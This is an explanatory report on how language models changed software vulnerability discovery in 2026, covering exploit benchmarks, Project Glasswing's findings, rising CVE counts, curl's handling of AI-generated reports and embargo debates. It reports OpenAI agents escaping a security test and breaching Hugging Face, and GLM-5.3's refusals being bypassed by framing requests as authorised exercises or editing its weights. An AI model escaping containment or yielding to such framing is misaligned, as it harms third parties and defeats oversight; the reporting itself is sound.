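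There is also good evidence that results depend on the model. With the same prompts and code, Heelan found that o3 recognised the known flaw in 8 of 100 runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 3, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in none. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai changed only the later stages of its training. According to Z.ai's figures, reported in My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*, the CyberGym score rose from 77.2% to 84.5%, and the score on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits, from 24.4% to 54.4%.

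Forescout used single prompts, an open-source agent framework called RAPTOR and its own additions to find four previously unknown flaws in OpenNDS, which runs login pages for public Wi-Fi networks. One was in code that Forescout's researchers had already examined by hand. The company doesn't say how many it would have found with the prompts alone.

### How fast open-weight models follow

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3. Z.ai launched the model on 14 August 2026, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights, or parameters, for two weeks of safety testing after the launch.

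In September 2026, Fasano and colleagues compared how well GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview build exploits. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56. ExploitBench uses known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. On 100 tasks from Anthropic's own benchmark, GLM-5.3 gained full control of a program's execution in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never gained full control. Both gaps between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are small enough to be due to chance.

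These tests start from flaws that someone has already found, so they provide little evidence about how models find unknown ones. That evidence comes from sessions with human researchers. In one, GLM-5.3 worked for about a day with less than an hour of a researcher's attention. It found several unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into a working exploit. Anthropic's researchers also used the model to find exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers. Kumari doesn't report how many sessions failed, or how Mythos Preview would have done with the same researchers and targets.

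Government testers found a similar gap. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading US models on its cyber tests, including models that only vetted users can access. CAISI (2026) had earlier judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be similar in cyber ability to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

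The leading closed models have also improved. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and the newer Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Z.ai's percentages are much higher than Anthropic's for the same benchmark, probably because they include credit for partial progress. CAISI describes ExploitBench as a series of milestones on the way to a complete exploit, and gave the open-weight Kimi K3 a score of 32%.

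Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to the models in its comparison, so it has an interest in presenting open-weight models as dangerous. But its estimate of GLM-5.3's abilities broadly agrees with CAISI's. Safeguards are also less effective when users can modify the model. GLM-5.3 refused a direct malicious request, but it complied 64% of the time when researchers presented the request as an authorised security exercise, and every time after they modified the weights to weaken its refusals.

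Searching for flaws is also becoming cheaper. Forescout ran all its test tasks on the open-weight DeepSeek 3.2 for less than $0.70. In another Anthropic experiment, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash received public information about two known flaws and built an exploit that used both. This took the model eight hours and a person 20 minutes, and cost $20.40.

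## What have language models found, and has it made attacks more common?

Researchers using language models have found flaws in widely used software, including OpenSSL, Firefox and Java, and its makers have confirmed and fixed them. New CVE records rose from 48,150 in 2025 to about 100,000 by mid-November 2026. AI search is probably the main cause, though nobody has measured its share. Attackers are known to use about 1.4% of new flaws. That share has stayed stable, so the number of flaws under attack grows with the total, though the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws showed no rise by July. Attackers also seem to start sooner after a flaw becomes public, but the published figures exaggerate their typical speed.

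### Finds that the software's makers confirmed

OpenSSL encrypts much of the world's internet traffic. On 27 January 2026 its maintainers published fixes for 12 previously unknown flaws, all of which AISLE had reported. Tomas Mraz, OpenSSL's chief technology officer, publicly confirmed that AISLE reported them, but only AISLE can say how much of the work its AI system did and how much its staff did.

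One of the 12 flaws was of high severity, one was moderate and ten were low. The high-severity flaw (CVE-2025-15467) is a memory overflow that happens before the library checks any key, so an attacker doesn't need a valid one. According to AISLE, OpenSSL has historically had fewer than one flaw a year at that level or above. Three of the 12 date from 1998 to 2000. AISLE also found three of the six flaws fixed in curl's January 2026 release. A release can only fix flaws that somebody has reported, so the fact that AISLE found all 12 in the OpenSSL release partly reflects where it chose to look.

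Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, connected Anthropic's models to its existing fuzzing system and pointed them at old code in the browser engine. Its engineers found and fixed 271 bugs this way for Firefox 150, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities* reports that this was more than ten times as many as Claude Opus 4.6 had found for Firefox 148. The newer model, Mythos Preview, probably explains much of the increase, but improvements to Mozilla's own tools may have helped. OpenAI says its GPT-6 Cyber model, launched in November, has found 81 new flaws in Firefox.

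Calif, a security start-up, used the same OpenAI model to find a critical flaw in Java, CVE-2026-114938, according to ITPro's *Java4Shell*. The flaw is in code that decodes Base64, which uses hand-written processor instructions to run faster on certain Intel and AMD processors. A crafted input makes these instructions write 64 bytes into a space that may hold only 50. Calif used the flaw to break into Keycloak, a login system that thousands of organisations use.

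Oracle, which owns Java, fixed the flaw and credited two Calif researchers. The Vanguard USA's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Java4Shell Java Flaw* (2026) reports that Oracle rated the severity 8.1 and Calif rated it 9.2. A second security company, Blackpoint Cyber, used the flaw to crash a Java program and read secrets from its memory. Calif says that one of its researchers found the flaw in an hour and wrote an exploit in two more, for less than $200. That cost probably leaves out searches that found nothing.

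According to Business Standard (2026), OpenAI's agents escaped a security test in July 2026 and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone intending it. They did this within hours, while a person would probably have needed weeks.

### Project Glasswing, from candidates to patches

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to let selected companies and open-source projects search important software with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Outsiders can't check most of these findings. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis by a German news site, points out that flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find in their own software and fix quietly never enter Anthropic's public records.

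Anthropic's models scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and flagged 23,019 possible flaws. Anthropic estimated that 6,202 of these were high or critical in severity. By May, six outside security firms had checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws, but only 62.4% to be high or critical. At that rate, about 3,900 of the 6,202 would be high or critical.

Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects by 22 May, as Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, told a security mailing list the next day. In June the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, cited the same number and added that the projects had patched 97. Anthropic (2026) has since updated its dashboard:

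| | May to June 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 1,752 (serious ones only) | 6,376 |
| Judged to be real | 90.6% | 94.2% |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The number of candidates is a poor guide to how many flaws exist, because outside firms have checked only one in six. Checking is falling behind. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that on 8 October Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidates and had reviewed about 6,000. Within four weeks the candidates grew by almost 9,000 and the reviews by only a few hundred. Anthropic now sends many findings to maintainers without an outside check. These make up 3,225 of the 5,087 reports, and Anthropic warns that some may be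 false.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has followed the project since April. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he questions how 94.2% of the findings can be real when Anthropic has marked 1,654 as duplicates and withdrawn another 419. Anthropic's definition of the rate explains part of the discrepancy. The rate covers only findings that the outside firms reviewed, and it counts a bug as real even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer doesn't intend to fix it. A duplicate therefore doesn't lower the rate, although it gives the maintainer no new information.

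Duplicates make up 22.5% of the 7,349 findings that Anthropic has entered in its public ledger. Garrity's figure of 4.4% is lower because it is a share of all 37,966 findings, most of which are not in the ledger. The number of duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,650 between early September and early November, but Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches, so it may have marked many older duplicates at once.

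The unchecked reports seem to be of lower quality. By early November, the maintainers of curl had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from a scanning service that Anthropic launched in October. They judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and rated the other six low severity. Curl is one heavily tested project, so reports on other projects may be better.

Garrity also counts only 217 fixes, which he calls a staggering failure. He took the number from the ledger, while Anthropic's dashboard for the same date gives 629, possibly because the ledger marks a flaw as fixed only after Anthropic has published its details. Even the higher number is only 12% of the reported flaws, up from 6% in June. Many of the reports are recent, and Anthropic describes patches as a more reliable measure than its rate of real findings, but a lagging one.

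### Twice as many CVE records

VulnCheck counted 100,222 CVE records for 2026 on 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). The tracking site CVE.ICU listed 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. FIRST, which owns CVSS, puts the 2025 total at 49,972. By any of these counts, the 2026 total is already about double that of 2025, with six weeks of the year left.

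FIRST had expected a much smaller rise. In February 2026 its median forecast for the year was about 59,000, according to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026), although FIRST called 70,000 to 100,000 entirely possible and put the upper end of its range near 118,000. It later raised its forecast to about 66,000. NVD had 45,207 new flaws by late July, and more than 50,000 followed in the next three and a half months, over twice the earlier monthly rate. If that pace continues, the year will end at around 120,000, slightly above the upper end of FIRST's range.

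The number of recorded vulnerabilities has risen partly because GitHub and VulnCheck have expanded their cataloguing and added records for old flaws that nobody had numbered. There is also more software, and some open-source projects are getting serious security attention for the first time.

Large companies are also finding far more flaws in their own products. Business Standard reported that Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in its July update, compared with 309 a year earlier. Microsoft disclosed 642 that month, nearly five times as many as in July 2025, and a Chrome update fixed 433, compared with 11. Google itself had reported 401 of the 433.

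These causes overlap with AI search. Chrome's director of engineering attributed the increase to better AI models and to Google's investment in using them. Microsoft declined to comment and Oracle did not respond, so their figures show that they fixed more flaws but not why. A CVE record doesn't have to state how the flaw was found, so nobody can calculate how much each cause contributed.

### Why Anthropic's share looks so small

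By 9 November, VulnCheck could attribute only 442 of the year's CVE records to Anthropic, about 0.5%. Garrity searched CVE records, GitHub advisories, changes to the Linux kernel and Anthropic's ledger for credits, and checked advisories by hand. But his colleague Josh Bressers told The Register that AI search is behind "a majority of what we're seeing".

Both can be right, because a credit usually names a person or a company, not the tool they used. Oracle credited the Java flaw to two researchers at Calif, so a search for credits to OpenAI would miss it. The 401 flaws that Google reported in Chrome count as Google's. A Glasswing partner that finds a flaw in its own product with Mythos Preview has no reason to credit Anthropic. Many researchers also use models from other developers, or Claude without Anthropic's involvement.

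Some flaws that Anthropic finds also never become CVE records. Maintainers sometimes ship a fix without publishing an advisory, and 503 of the 733 identifiers issued for findings in the ledger are for GitHub advisories, which don't always have a CVE number. Most of the candidates are still waiting to be reviewed or reported.

The 442 is therefore a minimum for one company's credited finds, and a poor guide to the total found with AI. Bressers works with the data every day, but his "majority" is a judgement rather than a count. If he is right, people using AI found more than 25,000 of the additional flaws published this year. The jumps at Google and Mozilla make that plausible, but they cover only two companies, both of which invested heavily in the search.

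### Are attackers using more flaws?

VulnCheck's catalogue of exploited flaws is broader than CISA's. KIberblick reports that it had 1,363 entries for 2026 by mid-November, about 1.4% of the year's CVE records, and that this share is stable. If the share was also 1.4% in 2025, that year had about 670 entries. The stable share would then be much less reassuring than it looks, because the number of exploited flaws would have roughly doubled along with the total number of CVE records.

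By contrast, Business Standard reported in July that the number of exploited flaws in CISA's catalogue had not risen that year, despite the surge in discoveries. CISA's criteria are strict, so the catalogue grows slowly and may miss an increase in minor attacks. Business Standard's report also predates most of the jump in CVE records. Help Net Security likewise reported that the share of flaws needing urgent action and the work of patching the most dangerous ones had both held steady.

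More recent evidence still doesn't show a wave of break-ins. Of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, attackers had exploited two by 9 November, or 0.45%. One of them, CVE-2026-26980, is an SQL injection in the publishing program Ghost that lets visitors read the database without logging in, as in the web shop's worst case. At the general rate of 1.4%, attackers would have exploited about six. Chance alone would produce two or fewer about one time in twenty, so the difference may be real, but many of these flaws are also too recent for attackers to have used them. Nobody had reported attacks on the Java flaw by 17 November, the day Calif published its details.

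*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) lists two October analyses that doubted a wave of breaches was arriving, including "Discovery ≠ Exploitation" by Cisco's security group Talos. Defenders have found many of the new flaws and fixed them before publishing them, which would explain why attacks have not risen as much as discoveries.

These figures all count flaws, not attacks. A catalogue gains one entry whether attackers use a flaw against one company or ten thousand, so attacks could become more common without any change in the exploited share. The catalogues also don't record whether attackers used a language model. They can show whether the surge in discoveries has given attackers more flaws to use, but not whether AI has made individual attackers more productive.

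### How quickly attacks begin

Two widely quoted figures suggest that attackers have become faster, but their 2026 values differ by a factor of 80. Alexander Leslie of the security company Recorded Future told Bloomberg that the average time attackers took to exploit a flaw fell from 72 hours in 2025 to 24 hours in 2026. VulnCheck reports a median of 120 days between a CVE's publication and its exploitation in 2025, and 80 days in the first half of 2026.

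The gap is too large to come from the difference between an average and a median. If the median is 80 days, half of the flaws took at least that long, so the average must be at least 40 days, even if attackers used the other half immediately. This counts flaws that attackers used before publication as taking no time. Recorded Future must be measuring a different set of flaws or counting from a different moment.

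The starting point alone can make that much difference. Suppose that five flaws become public on the same day and attackers first use them after 10, 40, 80, 150 and 300 days, each time one day after someone publishes a working proof of concept. The median time from publication is 80 days, while the average time from the proof of concept is 24 hours.

A third figure measures time from the release of a proof of concept. According to KIberblick, the security company CrowdStrike found that 88% of attacks for which a proof of concept was public began within 48 hours of its release. This is a good reason to patch quickly once one appears, but the figure covers only flaws that attackers used, and most flaws are never exploited.

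The fall in VulnCheck's figure from 120 to 80 days may partly result from the increase in new records. If the company groups flaws by the date of the first attack, twice as many new flaws give attackers more recent ones to choose from, so the typical age of an exploited flaw falls even if nobody works faster. If it groups them by publication date, a flaw published in early 2026 had only a few months for attackers to use it, so the slowest cases are missing. Attackers have probably become faster, since models can turn a public patch into an exploit within hours, but these figures don't show by how much.

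### The strain of patching

Every confirmed flaw needs a fix that someone has to install. Hendrix and Faler report that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. The Linux kernel's maintainers are also handling more fixes. Before each release, Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, publishes a series of test versions called release candidates, which normally shrink as the release approaches. In August 2026 he called unusually large late candidates the new normal and attributed many of the fixes to reviews by AI tools, according to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* (2026).

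In early November Torvalds was more hopeful. The maintainer of BPF, a part of the kernel that runs small programs supplied by users, had told him that AI tools were now providing fixes there at a higher rate than bug reports. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* (2026) quotes him as seeing this as a sign that the tide may be starting to turn, though he thought most other areas were not there yet. The Register went further, with a headline about signs that the flood had "peaked". But when fixes outnumber reports, the backlog in that part of the kernel shrinks, which can happen while people still find as many flaws as before.

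The optimism had faded later that month, when Torvalds called the 22 November release candidate "huge". Two days later he reluctantly accepted a late change of 41,197 lines to one of the kernel's file systems. LinuxStans' *Why Linus Torvalds Is Furious About an AI-Heavy Linux Pull* (2026) reports that most of the lines were tests and that AI had generated most of the bug fixes. Torvalds warned that both people and AI add new bugs when they fix old ones. He argued that a bug that stayed hidden for years is subtle by definition, so its fix also touches subtle code and can easily be wrong.

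A series of outages in mid-November raised the same concern about the systems that receive the patches. These are the causes that the organisations or officials gave, mostly as reported in WSOC-TV's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026):

| Date | Organisation | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | A server upgrade failed because of a hidden defect in an earlier network fix |
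| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | A network malfunction |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug affecting internal hardware |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Scheduled maintenance |

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, blamed the outages on pressure to patch AI-found flaws immediately and often all at once. Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities* reports that Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said she suspected the same. Head Topics' *String of tech outages hits Microsoft, FAA, United, JPMorgan, Apple, Marriott* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some NSA systems had not come back up as expected after patching that followed October's alert about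 flaws in PHP.

Hurried patching fits the other cases less well. Officials grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours on 13 November, and Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that the main suspected cause is a router a contractor had installed. Microsoft denied that AI had caused its outage. It had begun installing the faulty network fix in the summer without at first explaining its purpose, and the fix may or may not have been for security. Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford, told the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) that a common cause for all the failures seemed very unlikely but that he could not rule it out. Hurried patching is a credible explanation for the NSA's outage, but a guess for most of the others.

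## How are flaws found with language models reported, and what goes wrong?

Researchers normally report a flaw privately and wait for a fix before they publish it. This works if few other people will find the same flaw in the meantime, and if maintainers can check reports about as fast as they arrive. Language models make both less likely, because people with similar tools find the same flaws and can produce reports much faster than anyone can check them. Most of the reports that the curl project received in 2025 were worthless. By autumn 2026 most described real mistakes, although many of these were harmless. Some maintainers now handle minor flaws in public, and governments and companies are building shared systems for fixing flaws, but there is little evidence yet that these measures work.

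### Two assumptions behind private reporting

When the researcher reports the web shop's flaw privately, she and the maintainers agree on an embargo, a period in which nobody publishes the details. If she published at once, attackers would know about the flaw in the search box before any merchant could install a fix. But the embargo protects customers only if no attacker finds the flaw while it lasts. That was a reasonable assumption when finding a flaw in well-tested software took an expert weeks.

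When many people point similar models at the same code, they can report the same flaws. In May 2026, Linus Torvalds called the Linux kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were finding the same things with the same tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the load balancer HAProxy, has seen the same flaw reported several days in a row, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*.

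Handling a report also takes time. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, writes in *The pressure* (2026) that he verifies the claim, judges its importance, writes a patch, works out when the mistake entered the code, writes an advisory for users, and discusses all of this with the reporter and the rest of the security team. In his slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he estimated that each issue takes hours to days of work and noted that better reports take longer.

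The same slides quote an example from the security company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a business program with 1.8 million lines cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, an engineer would need 1,780 hours to review them. Contrast Security priced that review at $128,000, about 400 times the cost of the scan, not including any fixes.

### curl, from invented reports to accurate ones

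For years curl ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for reporting vulnerabilities, on a platform called HackerOne. When Stenberg explained why the bounty had to end, he wrote that the share of submissions that were real vulnerabilities had fallen from more than 15% to below 5% in 2025. Many of the reports had been made up by language models. One that he dissects in his talk names a function curl doesn't have and includes a debugger session for a crash that never happens. In one week of December 2025, curl received twelve submissions on HackerOne and confirmed none, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 20 December, although good reports came in the same week, some by email. Stenberg also noted that HackerOne's figures suggested such submissions affected curl more than the average open-source project, so its experience in 2025 may not be typical.

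The project stopped paying for reports on 1 February 2026 and moved its reporting to GitHub. A month later it returned to HackerOne, still without payment. According to Stenberg's blog posts on security, GitHub sent the full text of each confidential report by email, gave the project no way to publish invalid reports, and did not let it enter its own CVE numbers.

By April, invented reports had almost disappeared, and curl was getting more good reports than ever. The end of the bounty may have helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, because maintainers of other projects saw the same change, including many who don't use HackerOne. In a post that Elektroniktidningen quoted, Stenberg mainly credits better tools. Some invented reports still arrive. In August, curl banned a researcher whose AI tool seemed to have badly misled him.

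The good reports created a new problem because there were so many of them. In late May, Stenberg wrote that curl was receiving reports at four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day (quoted in Willison, 2026, *26th May 2026*). According to his weekly email of 26 June, curl's June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for the project. The team then refused all vulnerability reports in July so that its members could rest. curl is a CVE Numbering Authority, and the rules for these authorities require an answer within 72 hours for some critical flaws. In a post of 3 August, Stenberg recalled telling people who reminded him of this that a supervising body could assign CVE numbers in an emergency, but no emergency arose.

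When curl reopened on 3 August, the team expected a month's worth of reports at once. It received seven in the first week and confirmed one, according to Stenberg's emails from August. Many people had apparently not saved up their findings, or had lost interest. But Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October describes about ten new reports a day and thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release. That week, the team decided to handle less serious flaws in public.

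Some people advise Stenberg to ignore any report that involved AI. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he answers that the reports are typically accurate, though much too wordy, and that a real vulnerability endangers users no matter how someone found it. He and some colleagues also sell support for curl, so they have a contractual duty to some customers to fix real vulnerabilities.

### False reports, ordinary bugs and vulnerabilities

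In his October talk, Stenberg described AI as great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding security context. A false report describes a mistake that isn't there. An ordinary bug is a real mistake that gives an attacker nothing useful, such as one that makes a web shop sort orders wrongly. A mistake is a vulnerability only if an attacker can exploit it. In 2026, before a batch from Anthropic's scanning service arrived in November, an average of about 43% of curl's vulnerability reports described ordinary bugs.

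Two batches for which curl has published a full breakdown show the difference:

| Source | Claimed vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan with Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Anthropic's scanning service, November 2026 | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

The three false alarms in May were about limitations that curl's documentation already describes. In November, 41 of the 45 reports pointed to a real mistake, but only five (11% of the 45) described a vulnerability, all of low severity. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, concludes that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call mistakes vulnerabilities. The change proposed in one report would have introduced the flaw that the report described. The 11% rate is not fully comparable with earlier rates because curl had recently raised its threshold for low-severity vulnerabilities.

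The curl project can simply fix an ordinary bug, but a vulnerability also needs a CVE number and an advisory, and security teams around the world then have to decide whether to update. Stenberg estimates that curl runs in about thirty billion places. He says many new reports depend on combinations of options that no real program is likely to use, so a CVE record for them creates work without protecting anyone.

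The curl team considered dismissing every low-severity report, but a reporter can appeal if a CNA refuses to assign a CVE number. In December 2025, curl fixed a bug in how it checked certificates for host names that begin with a dot, which the internet's naming system does not allow. The team judged that an attack needed too many unlikely conditions for the bug to count as a vulnerability. The reporter disputed this in February 2026. MITRE asked curl for its reasons three times, received nearly the same answer each time, and agreed with curl on 24 June, more than four months after the dispute began.

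Some findings are serious. On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a memory error in curl that she had found with the company's scanner. In the worst case, a malicious server could use it to run code on the computer of someone uploading a file. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours and rated its severity high, a level it had given to only two other CVEs since 2021. By mid-November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with 188 published in its whole history up to May.

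### The load on other projects

OpenSSL's security inbox went from about nine messages a month to roughly 70, its team told Infosecurity Magazine in August. Nick Craig-Wood's rclone received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of summer 2026. Craig-Wood, quoted by Willison, says GitHub used to assign CVE numbers for rclone's advisories in two or three days but by August took three to four weeks, so he now publishes fixes with a placeholder where the number should be. Willison also reports that version 19 of the database PostgreSQL came out two months later than usual, mainly because its developers had to deal with a flurry of AI-reported issues.

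Organisations that pay for reports have become stricter. In May, GitHub began to require a working proof of concept that demonstrates a concrete effect on security, after reports without one had flooded its bounty programme. It also closes reports on topics it has publicly ruled out, which can lower the sender's reputation score on HackerOne. On 1 October, Google stopped accepting submissions to its reward programme for open-source software, which it will reassess in early 2027. TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* attributes the suspension to a rise in invalid and irrelevant reports, many of them apparently AI-generated.

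Google's trouble in October was thus more like curl's in 2025 than curl's in 2026. Google was still paying for reports and curl wasn't, which fits the idea that rewards attract careless submissions. But the two programmes cover different software and may judge reports differently, so the comparison doesn't establish that they do.

Stricter filters and long queues also affect good researchers. Shubham Shah, co-founder of the security company Assetnote, told Help Net Security that organisations now take far longer to review legitimate reports. He said he can't see himself continuing to send original research to programmes that treat him like an unknown reporter despite his decade of contributions.

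### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is the language in which WordPress and Drupal are written, so a flaw in it can expose a large number of websites. As Wiz's timeline of its discovery in August shows, finding a flaw and confirming it against both programs took its researchers two days. Reporting and repairing it took another two months. Willison reproduces the timeline from Wiz and an account by the PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development:

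| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 August | Wiz finds the first flaw |
| 24 August | Wiz reports the flaws to PHP's security team |
| 21 September | PHP acknowledges the reports and starts work on a fix |
| 20 October, about 15:00 UTC | Two CVE numbers start to circulate online |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP publishes its advance notice early |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | The security firm Calif publishes a video by mistake |
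| 21 October, 14:00 | New time for the release, a day earlier than planned |

In the first leak, someone posted two CVE numbers with the wrong release time and a severity score of 10.0 instead of 9.2, but no technical details. PHP's developers nevertheless brought the release forward from 22 October. Calif, which had also reported the issues to PHP, then published a video of its proof of concept working against several targets. It deleted the video, but copies spread. The PHP Foundation believes that the video helped other people build working attacks faster. On the day of the release, Willison wrote that exploits had been circulating since the previous night, so some people probably had them before anyone could install the fix.

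People caused both leaks, and similar leaks happened before language models existed. Language models may let an outsider do more with a small hint, although nobody has shown how many of the exploits in this case came from a model. The delays were also ordinary. PHP's security team took 28 days to acknowledge the reports and another 30 to release the fix. Throughout, the embargo depended on at least two security firms and everybody who prepared the release staying silent.

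### Do embargoes still make sense?

In late April 2026, the maintainer Jeremy Stanley wrote to oss-security, a public mailing list about flaws in open-source software, that he was tempted to assume others could easily find any vulnerability a model had found, and to stop keeping such flaws secret. Clemens Lang, who works on encryption at Red Hat, replied the next day that several independent groups using models had reported the same issue to his team while it was still under embargo.

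The debate continued through May. Bachmeyer (2026) argued in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that maintainers should treat a flaw found with a public model as if it were already public. The next person to find it may only send a duplicate report, but may also be an attacker who exploits it while the maintainers keep it secret. Secrecy also slows the repair because fewer people can help. Alan Coopersmith pointed out that the maintainers of the Linux kernel and of three widely used programs for looking up internet addresses were leaning toward the same approach. Tarreau has called embargoes pointless for flaws that widely available tools can find.

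ROI AI, a company that had reported flaws to open-source projects, argued for keeping reports private because this lets maintainers work at their own pace, while public reports help attackers and add pressure. It had sent about a dozen reports to one project, and nobody had called any of them a duplicate. It also suggested that duplicates are useful because they show which flaws to fix first. Bachmeyer agreed that duplicates are informative, but saw them as a reason to drop the embargo and act quickly. He gave more weight to Lang's account because Lang handles such reports for a large vendor, while ROI AI knew only what had happened to its own reports.

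The disagreement depends largely on how likely attackers are to find the same flaw. Suppose that a fix takes 30 days in secret and 7 days in public, and that p is the probability that an attacker finds the flaw during the secret work. If the maintainers work in public, attackers know about the flaw for 7 days. If they work in secret and any attacker who finds the flaw does so on the first day, the expected exposure is 30p days, which equals 7 days when p is about 23%. If attackers who find it do so halfway through the 30 days on average, the expected exposure is 15p days, which equals 7 days when p is about 47%.

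Secrecy looks somewhat better than this if we take into account the number of attackers, because publication informs all of them, while a private discovery informs only one. It looks worse if users could protect themselves before the fix, for instance by switching off the faulty feature. Nobody has measured p. The nearest available figure is the share of duplicates in Anthropic's public ledger, 22.5% of its findings, but that measures how often other honest researchers had already reported the same flaw, perhaps long before.

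curl chose a compromise based on severity. Since 26 October, reporters have had to submit low and medium flaws as public issues on GitHub, and only high and critical ones stay private. Over the last few years, the team could quickly assess more than 90% of submissions as less than high. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg admits that the change gives attackers a slightly longer window and doesn't reduce the work per report, but he hopes that more people will share that work. Whenever curl announces fixes, researchers with AI tools search them for omissions and similar mistakes. In a public process, they can do this before the release instead of after it.

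Attackers will probably watch curl's repository as well. The OCaml maintainer Anil Madhavapeddy, whose website received probes for a flaw about ten minutes after the fix became public, argues that existing embargo practices can't cope with this speed. Under curl's new process, the discussion and the fix are visible immediately, but curl publishes the full CVE record only with the next release, perhaps several weeks later. Companies that rely on CVE records will therefore learn about flaws later than anyone who watches the repository.

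The curl project still used an embargo for its most serious flaw of the year, the memory error that Tong reported. It shortened its release cycle from eight weeks to six so that it could release the fix on 14 October, 29 days after the report. It alerted Linux distributors and paying customers in advance and kept the details private until the release. This shows that a small team can still keep an embargo when it confirms a report within hours, but this case and the PHP leak are too little evidence to judge embargoes in general.

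### Records of flaws that never existed

A report of an invented flaw wastes maintainers' time, and if the flaw gets a CVE record, it can mislead everyone who uses the public list. In August 2026, the security company JFrog examined 55 CVE records from one GitHub repository and found that a model had made up the flaws in 54 of them. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that six of the records described supposedly critical flaws in the database program SQLite. The records had reached the US government's database, and one invented flaw had a severity score of 10.0.

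The CVE process makes this possible because the information required for a record can be supplied without running the software and seeing it fail. A model can write a convincing description in seconds, and a page in a public repository can serve as the reference. NVD then copies the record, and its staff no longer analyse every entry. NVD's worst-case scoring rule could give an invented flaw a score of 10.0, although it is unclear whether that happened here.

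A software maker that is a CNA is better protected from false CVE records, because it decides first whether a reported flaw in its product is real. Stenberg lists an end to "bogus CVEs" as a benefit of curl being a CNA. Other projects may learn of a false record only after it is public. Constantin thinks the AI agents that companies now trust to fix real bugs are the most likely to be fooled by such records. An agent told to fix every critical flaw could change sound code because of a flaw that never existed.

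### Proofs and patches

Most maintainers ask reporters to do more of the work themselves. Torvalds wants people who find a bug with AI to read the documentation, write a patch and add something of their own. On the mailing list, Klyver (2026, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*) demanded that anyone using a model confirm that the bug is real and reproduce it. Stenberg's guide for reporters asks for a short opening paragraph written by a human, a script that triggers the problem, a proposed patch, and the earliest affected version. He argues that someone who can't explain the flaw in a few sentences doesn't understand it well enough to report it.

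Such scripts filter out invented bugs, but they don't show that a real bug is dangerous. Anthropic's scanner attached them to its findings in curl, and most of those findings were still harmless. GitHub's rule is stricter because it also requires evidence of a security impact.

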